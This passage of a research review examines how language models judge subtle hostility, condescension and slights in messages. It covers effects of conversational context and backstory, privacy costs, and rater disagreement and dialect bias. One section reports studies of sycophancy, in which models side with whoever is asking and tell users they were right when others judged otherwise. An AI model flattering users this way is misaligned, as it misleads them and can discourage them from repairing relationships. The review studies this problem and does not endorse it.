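| None | 61% | 6% |

The researchers selected these 36 excerpts, about 5% of the 721 usable ones, because the models' majority label differed from the human one. The excerpts are useful for seeing what kinds of mistakes occur, but not for estimating how often models misjudge a discussion.

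Many of the disagreements did not involve hostility. The models flagged greetings, a bare "Yes" and a moderator managing the speaking order as needing a response, whereas most of the people did not. The instructions may explain part of the difference, because they warned the people, but not the models, that too many interventions can put participants off. However, Tsirmpas and colleagues report that the models' judgements stayed broadly consistent when the prompts included such a warning.

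In the more worrying cases, people found a thread condescending or hostile and most of the models did not. In an argument about gender roles and childcare, one user aimed a crude description of pregnancy at another. All ten people and the two Llama models wanted to discourage this. Of the other four models, three chose positive reinforcement and one chose both positive reinforcement and discouragement. Tsirmpas and colleagues think the models probably respond to the exchange of arguments and overlook the hostile way people deliver them.

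That explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. The researchers did not ask the models for reasons, because the reasons models give can be misleading. The prompt also invited the models to reward good discussion, so a model could answer "positive" because the arguments were good, without judging whether anyone was insulting.

The examples also don't fit subtle hostility well. The description of pregnancy was crude rather than polite. The researchers also present "You are simply wrong" as condescending or hostile, but it is ordinary disagreement unless the rest of the thread makes it worse. Yue and Vance found the opposite problem with newer models, which flagged too many acceptable comments containing "you". Yue and Vance asked the models whether a comment was toxic rather than whether a facilitator should step in, and this difference in prompts may explain some of the contrast.

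### From a group to one person

Most research on implied hostility concerns groups. When one person belittles another, the inferences are the same but often require different knowledge. Hostility towards a group usually relies on a stereotype widely repeated in public, which may have appeared in a model's training data. The chairman's message relies on his opinion of one treasurer.

Models can still miss hostility that depends on public knowledge. In *ParsHate* (2026), researchers trained a Llama 3 model to detect hate in Persian. The model reached an F1 of 0.84 on explicit hate but only 0.02 on hate that relied on cultural or historical references, which made up almost half of the implicit hate in the data.

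Some condescension falls between the two kinds because the writer addresses one person but assumes something about a group. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) discusses the compliment "It's so inspiring that you can make your own coffee". Said to a disabled person, it implies that nobody expected them to manage. The remark comes from a collection of 200 social media comments in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2024), which found that AI models rated such comments as less toxic than disabled people did.

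Disabled readers don't always agree with each other either. Smith and colleagues had GPT-4o write a story in which a blind woman feels "a sense of accomplishment" as the smell of fresh coffee fills the room. A third of the participants who judged this sentence called it ableist, so many of them would have disagreed with a detector whether it flagged the sentence or passed it.

Research specifically on condescension is older or uses older methods. Wang and Potts (2019), in *TalkDown*, argue that readers often can't detect condescension from a single remark, and they improved a classifier by giving it the surrounding discussion. Xiang, Wang and Cortés Lemos (2026), in *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin*, reached an F1 of only 0.528 in detecting patronising language about vulnerable groups. They used BERT, an older model, so their result is weak evidence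 about current language models.

The Chinese comment threads that Zheng and colleagues collected are closer to personal hostility. By their labels, 10,258 comments attack individuals and only 740 attack groups. About a third of the attacks are implicit. Their system first checks the comment alone for an open attack. If it finds none, a second model checks for an implied attack, using the earlier comments in the thread as context.

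Zheng and colleagues report separate scores for explicit and implicit abuse in a collection of abusive Catalan comments, but not for the Chinese threads. A general model without special training correctly classified about 78% of the explicit abuse and 68% of the implicit abuse. Their trained system reached 98% and 81%. These results suggest that models also detect explicit hostility better than implicit hostility outside hate speech, although the size of the gap depends on the data and the model.

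### Slights at work

The best evidence on everyday slights between individuals comes from simulated space missions. *Assessing the feasibility of Large Language Models for detecting micro-behaviors* (Raut, Paromita and colleagues, 2025) used transcripts from five crews that each spent 45 days in a NASA habitat. The transcripts contain 13,058 speaking turns. The researchers labeled 17.8% of these as uplifting to a teammate and 3.3% as discouraging.

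Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, found 28% of the discouraging turns, and only 15% of the turns it flagged were discouraging. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged only about 6% of the other turns, so its precision was low largely because discouraging turns were rare.

The model was given more information than many real detectors would get: the previous three or four turns, several examples of each kind of remark and the teammate's reply. An app that checks messages before delivery wouldn't have the reply. But the transcripts left out the speakers' tone of voice, which may have been the only sign of some slights. Adding written definitions of the labels often made the results slightly worse. Raut and colleagues suspect the definitions were too abstract.

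This is solid evidence that a small 2024 model did badly on real conversations, but a current model could do much better. "Discouraging" is broader than verbal aggression, since someone can discourage a teammate without contempt.

Larger models from that period also missed slights. *Beyond Binary Moderation* (2025) tested GPT-4o on sexist and misogynistic remarks on GitHub and counted 103 misses in 440 cases, but only six false alarms. GPT-4o did not flag "another high school girl", which the researchers interpreted as an insult to someone's ability. Such remarks target a colleague through a stereotype, so they don't show how the model would handle the chairman's message.

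These results support applying findings about groups to individuals only to a limited extent. A model that misses a calm argument against a group may also miss a polite put-down, because detecting either one requires inferring an unstated claim. But a SoftHateBench score can't be used to predict how many put-downs the model would miss. A model could recognise every common stereotype and still lack the information about a person that it needs to detect a put-down, such as the fact that the treasurer has kept perfect accounts for twenty years.

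### What a more suspicious classifier costs

Making the model more sensitive to hidden hostility, the obvious remedy, is likely to have a drawback, as figures in Akben and Satko's *Advancing Harmful Content Detection in Organizational Research* (2025) show. The researchers inserted microaggressions, subtle slights that often concern someone's background, into half of a set of 1,000 workplace emails.

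When the researchers asked a language model about each email separately, it found 50% of the slights with a precision of 98%. They then had the model compare emails in pairs and pick the one with the stronger slight, and used a chess rating formula to turn the wins and losses into a score for each email. This method found 82% of the slights, but precision fell to 82%.

The loss of precision seems modest because half the emails contained a slight, but the figures imply that the false-positive rate rose from about 1% to 18%. The next table applies these rates to 1,000 emails, 50 of which contain a slight.

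| Method | Slights flagged | Acceptable emails flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about each email | 25 | 10 | 72% |
| Comparing emails in pairs | 41 | 171 | 19% |

The second method catches 16 more slights and raises 161 more false alarms, or about ten for each extra slight it catches. That trade-off might be acceptable to a researcher who reads every flagged email, but not to an employer who acts on the flags automatically.

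The exact trade-off between catching slights and raising false alarms is uncertain, because the researchers wrote the slights themselves and added them to unrelated emails. Comparing emails also only ranks them from better to worse, so a developer would still have to choose a cut-off. Where slights are rare, it would need to be stricter than the one used for these figures.

Giving a model more background can have a similar effect. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a language model wrote background notes for a classifier. One post warned that joining a far-right movement ruins people's lives. After the notes linked the movement to hateful ideas, the classifier labeled the warning hateful. Long notes also sometimes distracted the classifier from short, openly hateful posts, causing it to miss them. *Cracking the Code* (2025)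 likewise found that more information about coded hate speech made models more likely to misread neutral statements about sensitive groups.

Sincere concern is particularly vulnerable to this kind of false alarm. ToxiFrench includes a category called "deceptive benevolence", where a writer presents a hateful idea as polite or kind. A model that looks for false kindness may also misclassify sincere kindness as hostile. The Gemini model in Muminovic's test already flagged some sincere expressions of concern.

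At first sight, SoftHateBench suggests that false alarms are a minor problem. In a smaller test, Su and colleagues mixed hateful arguments with acceptable ones and reported an accuracy of 72.6% for GPT-5 mini. The scores fit a test in which half the items were acceptable and the hateful half came from the disguised level, where GPT-5 mini flagged 49.8%. Accuracy is then the average of that figure and the share of acceptable arguments that the model passed:

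share passed = 2 × 72.6% − 49.8% = 95.4%

GPT-5 mini therefore wrongly flagged about 5% of the acceptable arguments. By the same calculation, GPT-OSS wrongly flagged less than 1% and DeepSeek almost none.

But these acceptable arguments were easy to recognise. Su and colleagues made them by reversing the hostile conclusion, so a text might argue for welcoming a group instead of restricting it. A harder test would include sincere arguments that the group would dislike. A member of the club from the start of this section might write, "Retired members pay half price, so twelve more will leave us short. Should we raise the reduced rate?" Retired members may dislike this argument, but it doesn't demean them. A model that looks for a hidden conclusion could still classify it as an attempt to exclude them.

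Developers can limit the harm by separating mild hostility from severe hostility. On the scale that Törnberg and Chueri gave GPT-4.1, condescension scores only 1 out of 3. An app could respond to a 1 with a private note to the sender and take stronger action only at higher scores. The chairman would then learn that his message might sound patronising, and could still send it if he meant it kindly.

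## When the relationship decides what a sentence means

A classifier that reads only the chairman's message to the treasurer can't tell whether he meant it kindly. Friends would judge that by how he has treated her. They would doubt his kindness if they had watched him belittle her for years, but not if they had heard him defend her.

In *Words Like Knives*, published in November 2025, Shen and colleagues kept each conversation the same and changed what the reader knew about the two people, to measure how much this knowledge changes the judgements of people and language models. In their example, a mother tells her daughter, "You should spend more time at home with me." This sounds like another attempt to keep her daughter indoors if the mother is controlling, but like grief if she has just lost a friend. Jurgens, Seth and colleagues had already tried to judge whether a message is appropriate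 by modelling the relationship between sender and recipient in *Your spouse needs professional help* (2023).

### Invented people with a shared past

Arguments between people who know each other well are private and hard to collect, so the researchers had GPT-4 write them. They paired invented characters in 74 plausible relationships, split about evenly among friends, partners and relatives. GPT-4 then wrote 5,772 dialogues of up to 15 short turns. Some were neutral. In the others, each character had to say one or two subtly hurtful things.

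The hurtful turns followed the five forms of harmful communication in Nonviolent Communication (NVC), the method behind the SpeakSoftly app. The messages below are from an invented exchange between two brothers clearing out their parents' flat.

| Form | Invented message | Verbal aggression? |
|---|---|---|
| Moralistic judgement | "You're selfish and you always were." | Yes |
| Comparison that causes guilt or resentment | "Ana's brother drove all night to help her." | Not openly, though it implies a criticism |
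| Denial of responsibility | "I only shouted because you were late." | No, it shifts blame |
| Desire expressed as a demand | "Be here on Saturday or you'll regret it." | Yes, because of the threat |
| Talk of what someone deserves | "You threw out my records, so you deserve to lose the piano." | Arguably, as it defends a punishment |

These forms cover more than verbal aggression, and so did the rating question. The researchers asked people and models to rate from 1 to 4 how "problematic" each turn was, meaning how much it might harm the listener.

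GPT-4 also wrote two backstories of at most a paragraph each for every dialogue. The favourable one made a chosen character's words easier to understand, and the unfavourable one made them harder to excuse. GPT-4 was told to make the two backstories opposite extremes, and one suggestion in the instructions was a relationship that was secretly very toxic.

### How the backstory changed people's ratings

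Ninety-one online workers rated 120 of the dialogues, first as a whole and then turn by turn. Each worker saw either only favourable or only unfavourable backstories, and two workers rated each version.

The table shows how the unfavourable backstory changed their view of the chosen character. Cohen's d is the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the ratings are.

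| With the unfavourable backstory, people found | Cohen's d |
|---|---|
| The character's individual turns more problematic | 0.23 |
| The character a more problematic communicator overall | 0.55 |
| The character's way of communicating less understandable | 0.61 |
| The character's intentions more negative | 0.65 |
| The character less deserving of sympathy | 0.92 |

If the ratings follow a normal distribution, a d of 0.23 means that a randomly chosen rating from the unfavourable group is harsher than one from the favourable group about 56% of the time. The figure is 65% for a d of 0.55 and 74% for a d of 0.92. The effect on individual turns is probably small because most turns were harmless under either backstory, as a request like "Pass me the tape" would be.

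Shen and colleagues then examined whether sympathy explained the effect. In their statistical model, a favourable backstory increased sympathy (a coefficient of 0.31), and greater sympathy went with lower ratings of how problematic the character was (−0.46). Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of −0.14. But the same people gave both ratings, so the influence could also run the other way, with a harsh remark reducing readers' sympathy for a character.

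If sympathy is the explanation, a detector should not necessarily copy these raters. A backstory can change what a sentence means, as it does for the mother who wants company. It can also lead readers to forgive an insult from someone they like, though "You're an idiot" is still an attack when a grieving brother writes it. A developer would want the detector to account for the change in meaning but not the sympathy, and the ratings don't separate the two.

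### How the models used the backstory

The researchers asked GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate the same turns. Each model saw the turn alone, then with the whole conversation, then with the conversation and the backstory. The table gives the F1 scores in percent. They are not comparable with the F1 scores for yes-or-no decisions in earlier sections, because here the models chose among four levels.

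| Model | Backstory the raters had read | Turn alone | With conversation | With conversation and backstory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Favourable | 43.57 | 45.96 | 48.07 |
| GPT-4o | Unfavourable | 41.59 | 42.98 | 45.56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Favourable | 42.66 | 48.08 | 49.38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Unfavourable | 43.83 | 52.75 | 37.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Favourable | 42.73 | 45.99 | 46.54 |
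| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Unfavourable | 42.11 | 45.33 | 37.37 |

The people whose ratings served as the right answers had always read both the conversation and the backstory, so a model that used this information well should have agreed with them more as each piece was added. Adding the conversation raised all six scores, though GPT-4o's rise from 41.59 to 42.98 was not statistically significant. Adding a favourable backstory made no significant difference to any model. Adding an unfavourable one raised GPT-4o's score slightly but lowered Llama's and Gemini's below what they had scored on the turn alone.

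Shen and colleagues suggest that the models may have treated a difficult past as an excuse for harmful speech. Their own comparison of average ratings is evidence of the opposite for Llama and Gemini. A model overpredicts when it rates turns as more problematic than people do, and underpredicts when it rates them as less problematic.

| Model | Favourable backstory | Unfavourable backstory |
|---|---|---|
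| GPT-4o | 0.07 points too low | No significant difference |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.11 points too high | 0.25 points too high |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.04 points too low | 0.10 points too high |

With an unfavourable backstory, Llama and Gemini were harsher than people, likely because they judged even fairly harmless remarks harshly on the basis of the character's past. If they had been excusing harmful speech, they would have been more lenient. The prompt may have encouraged this harshness, because it illustrated the effect of a backstory with three sentences, including "You look better in the other dress", and gave each the maximum rating of 4 when the speaker had a bad history. The human raters reacted much more mildly to individual turns.

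These averages don't show how often a model misjudged individual turns, because ratings that are too high can cancel out ratings that are too low. GPT-4o matched the human average under the unfavourable backstory, but its F1 was only 45.56.

The models also predicted whether each turn would make the listener feel worse, the same or better. With favourable backstories, all three models' predictions were slightly more positive than the raters' judgements, by 0.08 to 0.12 points on a three-point scale. With unfavourable backstories, GPT-4o's and Llama's predictions were still a little too positive, while Gemini's were too negative. An app that relied on an overly positive prediction would let some hurtful messages through.

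On this question, the unfavourable backstory raised Llama's F1 from 58.24 to 61.38, even though it had sharply reduced the model's score for judging how problematic a turn was. Llama could evidently make some use of the backstory, so developers who want to include one should test more than one way of asking the question.

### From invented couples to real messages

GPT-4 wrote both the arguments and the backstories, which limits how well the study's findings apply to real relationships. Most raters found them believable, but a real couple's past rarely fits into a single, one-sided paragraph. Less extreme backstories would probably have changed the ratings less.

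The raters were also outsiders guessing how a fictional listener would feel. A real partner might be hurt by a phrase that strangers consider harmless, or might not mind one that shocks them. The reference ratings are also uncertain because only two people rated each version, and the average can be a rating that neither chose. The raters agreed especially poorly about which turns were demands when the backstory was favourable. NVC implies that it is hard to judge whether a turn is a demand before the listener has refused.

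The three models date from 2024 and early 2025. *AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same collection of dialogues, but on the easier task of deciding whether there was a conflict. Qwen-3.6-Max was right 91% of the time, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 80% and GPT-5.4 72%. 6% of GPT-5.4's answers were in an unusable format, which may have lowered its score, but not by enough to account for the whole gap with Qwen. The study did not compare results with and without a backstory, so it is unclear whether newer models would still overreact to an unfavourable one.

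They did test the value of earlier messages on another task, naming the emotion in a line of everyday dialogue. Without the preceding conversation, their system's accuracy fell from 66% to 61% with GPT-5.4 and from 63% to 56% with DeepSeek. Human judgements also depend on context, which changed 38.3% of them in *Calling the Bluff* (2026), a paper on harmful dialogue. But more context doesn't always bring a model's judgements closer to people's, as Yue and Vance found when they showed Claude Haiku 5.5 the comment each reply was answering.

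The best evidence from real private messages comes from *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2025), for which 26 people aged 12 to 18 donated 80,053 Instagram messages. Llama 4 Scout read each message it judged along with the 50 before it. If it detected harassment, it received a second prompt to reconsider more cautiously.

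The test set contained 7,525 messages that other people had sent to the donors, and human labellers considered 40 of them harassment.

| | Harassment found | Harassment missed | Acceptable messages flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout with 50 earlier messages | 24 | 16 | 109 | 18% | 60% |
| Older classifiers voting together | 16 | 24 | 82 | 16% | 40% |
| ToxicBERT, one message at a time | 13 | 27 | 135 | 9% | 33% |

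Llama wrongly flagged only 1.5% of the acceptable messages, but harassment was so rare that more than four in five of its flags were wrong. Lu and colleagues attribute its lead over the older classifiers to the conversational context. That is plausible, but they did not run Llama on single messages, so the lead could instead come from Llama being a better model. ToxicBERT did worse when it received whole conversations.

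Even these modest scores may be too high, because the researchers revised their prompts dozens of times while checking the results on the same labelled messages. The labels were also uncertain, since the labellers' agreement was only slightly better than chance (kappa 0.11) before a third person settled their disagreements. With just 40 cases of harassment, the true recall could be from about 45% to 74%.

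Some of the missed messages were openly contemptuous. One, paraphrased here, called all of a girl's pictures "really hideous" without naming or addressing her, though the conversation made it clear who was meant. The prompt may have contributed to the misses. It told the model not to stretch the meaning of a message and said that passive-aggressive messages are not harassment, and under that definition, fifty earlier messages are of little use for detecting subtle hostility.

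### What the history costs in privacy

SpeakSoftly checks each message on its own. If its developers included the last 50 messages with every check, the extra loss of privacy would be fairly small. The company running the model would already have processed nearly all of those messages, though it could now read them as a conversation.

A backstory is far more sensitive because it includes things the partners may never have typed into the app, such as an illness, a debt or an affair. Software can remove names, as Lu and colleagues did before they read the donated messages. But a model needs the events to interpret an argument, and a friend or colleague may recognise the couple from those events.

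Both people also need to be asked for permission. The teenagers in the Instagram study agreed to donate their archives, but other people wrote all the messages in the test set, and the paper doesn't mention asking them. In *I had nobody to turn to*, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 people about using chatbots for health and relationship advice and found that privacy concerns influenced whether they did so. Two partners may well differ in how much they are willing to share. In a couples' app, both can at least agree to have their messages checked, but that doesn't mean either has agreed to let the other write down their shared past for a company's model.

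A developer could avoid sending the history to an outside company by running an open model on the couple's own devices, but this may reduce accuracy. Lin and colleagues ran two OLMo models on their own hardware, and both correctly judged whether a dialogue contained a conflict only 50–53% of the time. Other small models may do better.

On the present evidence, recent messages are worth including. They improved the ratings of all three models in *Words Like Knives*, and using them reduces privacy only slightly in an app that already checks every message. There isn't yet a good case for asking couples for a backstory, which is much more intrusive, and an unfavourable backstory made two of the three models worse.

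### When one partner writes the history

Suppose Ivan sets up a chat app and describes his wife, Petra, as someone who nags and sulks. She writes, "You said you'd be home by seven." He replies, "Here we go again." A model that relies on Ivan's description may flag her fair complaint, a false positive, and miss his dismissive reply, a false negative. A human reviewer reading the same account might make the same mistakes, since the raters in Shen and colleagues' study judged people more harshly after reading an unfavourable backstory.

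Language models also tend to favour whoever is asking. For *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B both sides' accounts of 60 disputes and asked which side was right. They varied only which account they labelled "my side" and which "their side". The average effect on GPT-4.1 was large enough to turn odds of 100 to 1 against a position into odds of more than 100 to 1 in its favour, and the effect on Qwen was even larger.

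Telling the models to ignore which side was the user's did not remove the bias. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic (not to favour the user just for asking), it became biased against the user instead. It is more reliable to hide which party is the user by calling them "Person D" and "Person Q". A detector's prompt could label partners the same way, without revealing which of them wrote the backstory.

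Neutral names don't give a model the other person's side of the story, however. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers described a conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged that every writer was in the wrong, but on average the models told the writer they were not in 51% of cases. In a further experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

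Newer models may be less biased. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports sycophancy in 25% of relationship conversations and 9% of all guidance conversations. Sometimes Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. In a test built from conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. These figures come from an automated grader and concern advice, so they don't show how often a one-sided backstory would change a model's verdict on a message.

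Asking both partners for an account and letting each read the other's would expose some distortions, but it could also be dangerous. Someone whose partner is abusive may be afraid to describe the abuse where the partner will read it, and the model would then receive two accounts that omit it. If the accounts are private, an abusive partner can describe the other as unstable without being challenged. An app that asks for no backstory avoids both problems, though it will still misunderstand some messages that only the couple can interpret.

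## When people disagree about whether a message is aggressive

Ivan and Petra may agree on every fact about their marriage and still disagree about whether "Here we go again" was an attack. Strangers who read the message would probably disagree too. But testing a classifier requires a right answer for every message, and researchers usually get one by asking several people and using the majority's answer. If the vote was close, a classifier that gives the minority's answer is marked wrong, even though many people would agree with it.

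### Tweets sorted by agreement

Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?*, tested twelve language models, the newest from 2024, on 10,753 English tweets. Five trained raters had judged whether each tweet was offensive. All five agreed on only 42% of the tweets, and on 26% of those that the majority called offensive.

The table shows how often the models matched the majority. For comparison, the last two columns show how often a program that never flags anything and an average panel member would match it. Both columns are calculated from the number of tweets in each group, and the panel member's own vote counts towards the majority.

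| Raters' split | Tweets | GPT-4o | All twelve models | Never flagging | Average rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 4,535 | 94% | 79–94% | 81% | 100% |
| 4–1 | 3,156 | 81% | 62–81% | 65% | 80% |
| 3–2 | 3,062 | 60% | 54–60% | 55% | 60% |

On the most disputed tweets, the models did little better than a program that never flags anything. They also tended to flag too much. When three raters accepted a tweet and two called it offensive, the models flagged it more than half the time. Smaller trained classifiers also have trouble with disputed tweets. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) cites earlier research on the same tweets, in which these classifiers' F1 fell from about 0.91 on unanimous tweets to 0.62 on 3–2 splits.

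### How high can a score go?

Some of these errors are unavoidable. Suppose 60% of all possible raters would call a message aggressive. If researchers pick five raters at random, the chance that at least three of them call it aggressive is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

A classifier that always gave the wider public's majority view would therefore still disagree with about a third of such panels. For a message that 80% of people would call aggressive, it would agree with 94% of panels. If the splits in the tweet collection roughly match opinion in general, such a classifier would agree with a new panel on about 89% of the tweets. GPT-4o's overall accuracy of 80% would then be about 9 percentage points below the achievable limit, rather than 20. A classifier that scored 97% would probably have learned the habits of these particular raters.

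Disagreement between people doesn't explain all of the models' mistakes. GPT-4o misjudged about 270 of the tweets that people labeled unanimously, and GPT-3.5 misjudged about 950. The unanimous tweets are also better for comparing models, because the twelve scores span 15 points on them and only six points on the 3–2 splits.

A much newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, still makes mistakes on clear cases. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect judged whether its comments were sexist. GPT-5.6 Terra received the raters' definition of sexism but still flagged about a fifth of the comments that all three raters had judged not sexist. The researchers examined 89 of its false alarms that two smaller trained models had avoided. Of these, 35 were religious advice about modesty,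 such as telling a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation. All three raters had judged 23 of those 35 not sexist.

Three raters can agree about a comment even when other people would disagree. If a fifth of people would object to a comment, three randomly chosen raters will still all accept it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Some of the model's apparent mistakes on clear cases may therefore involve comments that a larger panel would have disagreed about.

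### What a majority vote hides

Suppose one flatmate writes to another, "Must be lovely to live where the pans wash themselves." Three of five raters call the message aggressive, and two call it a joke. A majority vote labels it "aggressive", the same label it would give a message that all five found vicious. The label doesn't show that the vote was close or which raters dissented. Those two may have been careless, or they may be the only raters who have lived with flatmates and so may understand the message better.

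Researchers can instead score a classifier against the distribution of answers, here 60% aggressive and 40% acceptable. The classifier estimates what share of people would call the message aggressive, and Bazaid and Zubiaga measure its error as

distance = 2 × |share of raters − estimated share|

The gap counts twice because an estimate that is too high for "aggressive" is too low for "acceptable" by the same amount. The distance ranges from 0, a perfect match, to 2, the worst possible. The table compares three invented classifiers that flag a message when their estimate is at least 50%.

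| Estimated share | Scored against the majority | Distance from the five raters |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Right | 0.8 |
| 55% | Right | 0.1 |
| 45% | Wrong | 0.3 |

The 45% estimate is counted as wrong when compared with the majority vote, although it is much closer to the raters' opinion than the 100% estimate is. If Chloe changed her mind, all three verdicts would reverse, but the distances would change by at most 0.4.

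Scoring against the distribution has a weakness too. A classifier that estimated 50% for every message would have a distance of only 0.2 on each 3–2 split, but it would be useless on clear insults. An app also has to decide whether to show a warning, so its developers need to know how often that decision is right as well as how close the estimates are.

Much of the disagreement is systematic rather than careless. One of Bazaid and Zubiaga's Moroccan raters called 35% of the test comments sexist, while the other two called 53–54% of them sexist. All the raters scored at least 95% on hidden check questions with obvious answers, so they probably differed in how strict they were. GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with the two stricter raters 83–85% of the time and with the third 73% of the time. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that 42.6% of the disagreement in HateXplain, a hate-speech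 dataset, was over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive.

### Can a model predict the split?

A developer could send disputed messages to a person if the model's confidence fell when people disagreed. Lu and colleagues measured confidence by running each model at five levels of randomness and taking the share of "offensive" verdicts. They then squared the difference between this share and the share of raters who called the tweet offensive, and averaged the results.

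GPT-4o's average error rose from 0.05 on unanimous tweets to 0.19 on 3–2 splits, where always answering 50% would have given an error of only 0.01. The models' verdicts were also consistent between runs, with a kappa above 0.75 even on the most disputed tweets, which Lu and colleagues call overconfidence. However, repeated runs only show whether a model would give the same verdict again, not what it would answer if asked how many people would object.

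Asking a model what share of people would choose a label predicts disagreement better than running the model repeatedly and counting its answers. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* On highly disputed items, asking for the share was more accurate in 98% of comparisons. Models trained to reason on problems with a single correct answer did worse than ordinary models in most comparisons on these items, though asking an ordinary model to reason step by step usually helped.

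Bazaid and Zubiaga also asked GPT-5.6 Terra how many of the three raters would call a comment sexist. Compared with a yes-or-no question, this reduced its average distance from the raters from 0.47 to 0.40 and slightly improved its match with the majority. But the model was only slightly better than chance at ranking disputed comments above unanimous ones, and no better than a simple program that used only word frequencies. Using such estimates to choose which messages a person reviews would miss many of the disputed ones.

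### Disputed messages as examples

Disputed messages can still help a model learn the boundary between aggressive and non-aggressive messages. Lu and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on 1,800 tweets from each group they included. The table shows its accuracy on separate test tweets.

| Training tweets | All test tweets | 5–0 splits | 3–2 splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 85% | 54% |
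| 5–0 | 76% | 89% | 58% |
| 3–2 | 74% | 87% | 56% |
| 5–0 and 4–1 | 80% | 93% | 61% |
| 4–1 and 3–2 | 83% | 95% | 62% |
| All three groups | 84% | 96% | 64% |

Training on all three groups worked best, but that version also had the most training data. The fairest comparison is between the two versions trained on two groups each, and the one trained without unanimous tweets did better, even on unanimous test tweets. Training on the 3–2 splits alone improved accuracy less but brought the model's confidence on disputed tweets closest to the raters' views.

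Examples in GPT-4o's prompt helped less. Adding one offensive and one acceptable tweet raised its accuracy from 80% to about 81%, whichever group they came from. Two pairs, one unanimous and one disputed, raised it to 84%. Every set of examples slightly increased the confidence error on the 3–2 splits, so developers shouldn't expect a few examples to make the model recognise doubtful cases.

### Judgements that look like feelings

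People also disagree about what kind of statement a sentence is. This matters for an app like SpeakSoftly, which has to tell feelings from judgements. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, used a linguistic theory that divides evaluative language into three categories:

- **Affect** expresses a feeling, as in "I was hurt."
- **Judgement** evaluates a person's behaviour or character, as in "You were cruel."
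- **Appreciation** evaluates a thing or event, as in "The party was dull."

Twenty-four linguistics students labelled sentences from 22 TED talks, with two students on each talk. A senior linguist labelled 440 of the sentences, and the researchers used those labels as the right answers for three language models. The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

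| Who is compared | Evaluative or not | Affect | Judgement | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The students with each other | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| The students and the linguist | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 30B and the linguist | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and the linguist | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral Large and the linguist | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

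Imamovic and colleagues conclude that the models agreed with the linguist more than the students did on all three categories. The comparison is unfair to the students because their agreement figure also includes their disagreements with each other. Neither the linguist nor any of the students was a native English speaker.

The models found 84–90% of the affect sentences but only 16–22% of the judgements, and they labelled many of the judgements they missed as affect. The students confused categories too, often because they disagreed about what the speaker was evaluating. One student labelled "I think it's been a weird 100 years" a judgement, though it evaluates a period of time and not a person.

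A model with this weakness might accept "I feel you were cruel" as an expression of feeling, although the sentence accuses the partner of cruelty. But speakers in TED talks rarely insult their audience, so the error rates may be quite different in arguments.

### Who rates and who writes

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found that ratings of offensiveness and politeness varied with the raters' gender, education and, most of all, age. A panel of students may therefore reach a different majority verdict on the same message than a panel of pensioners.

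The writer's dialect also affects these judgments. African American English has its own consistent grammar, in which "She be working late" means that she regularly works late. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) summarises research from 2019 in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive as other tweets. Raters called fewer of these tweets offensive when researchers told them the likely dialect. In a 2022 study, raters with more racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to object to anti-Black language. A classifier trained on labels from such raters can learn to make both errors.

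Newer language models also judge messages more harshly when they are written in African American English. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models on 20 pairs of messages with the same content, one in standard American English and one in African American English. All 19 were more likely to call the African American English version angry, by an average of 15 percentage points, and 18 were more likely to call it toxic, by an average of 9 points. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which SpeakSoftly uses.

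These gaps can't come from differences in the messages' content. They could be smaller in a chat app, though, because Törnberg created the dialect versions by applying a list of grammatical features, and real messages may use fewer of them at once. Changing only a person's name had much less effect, making texts with names common among Black Americans about one point more likely to be rated aggressive. Developers who test for bias by swapping names could therefore miss the larger effect of dialect.

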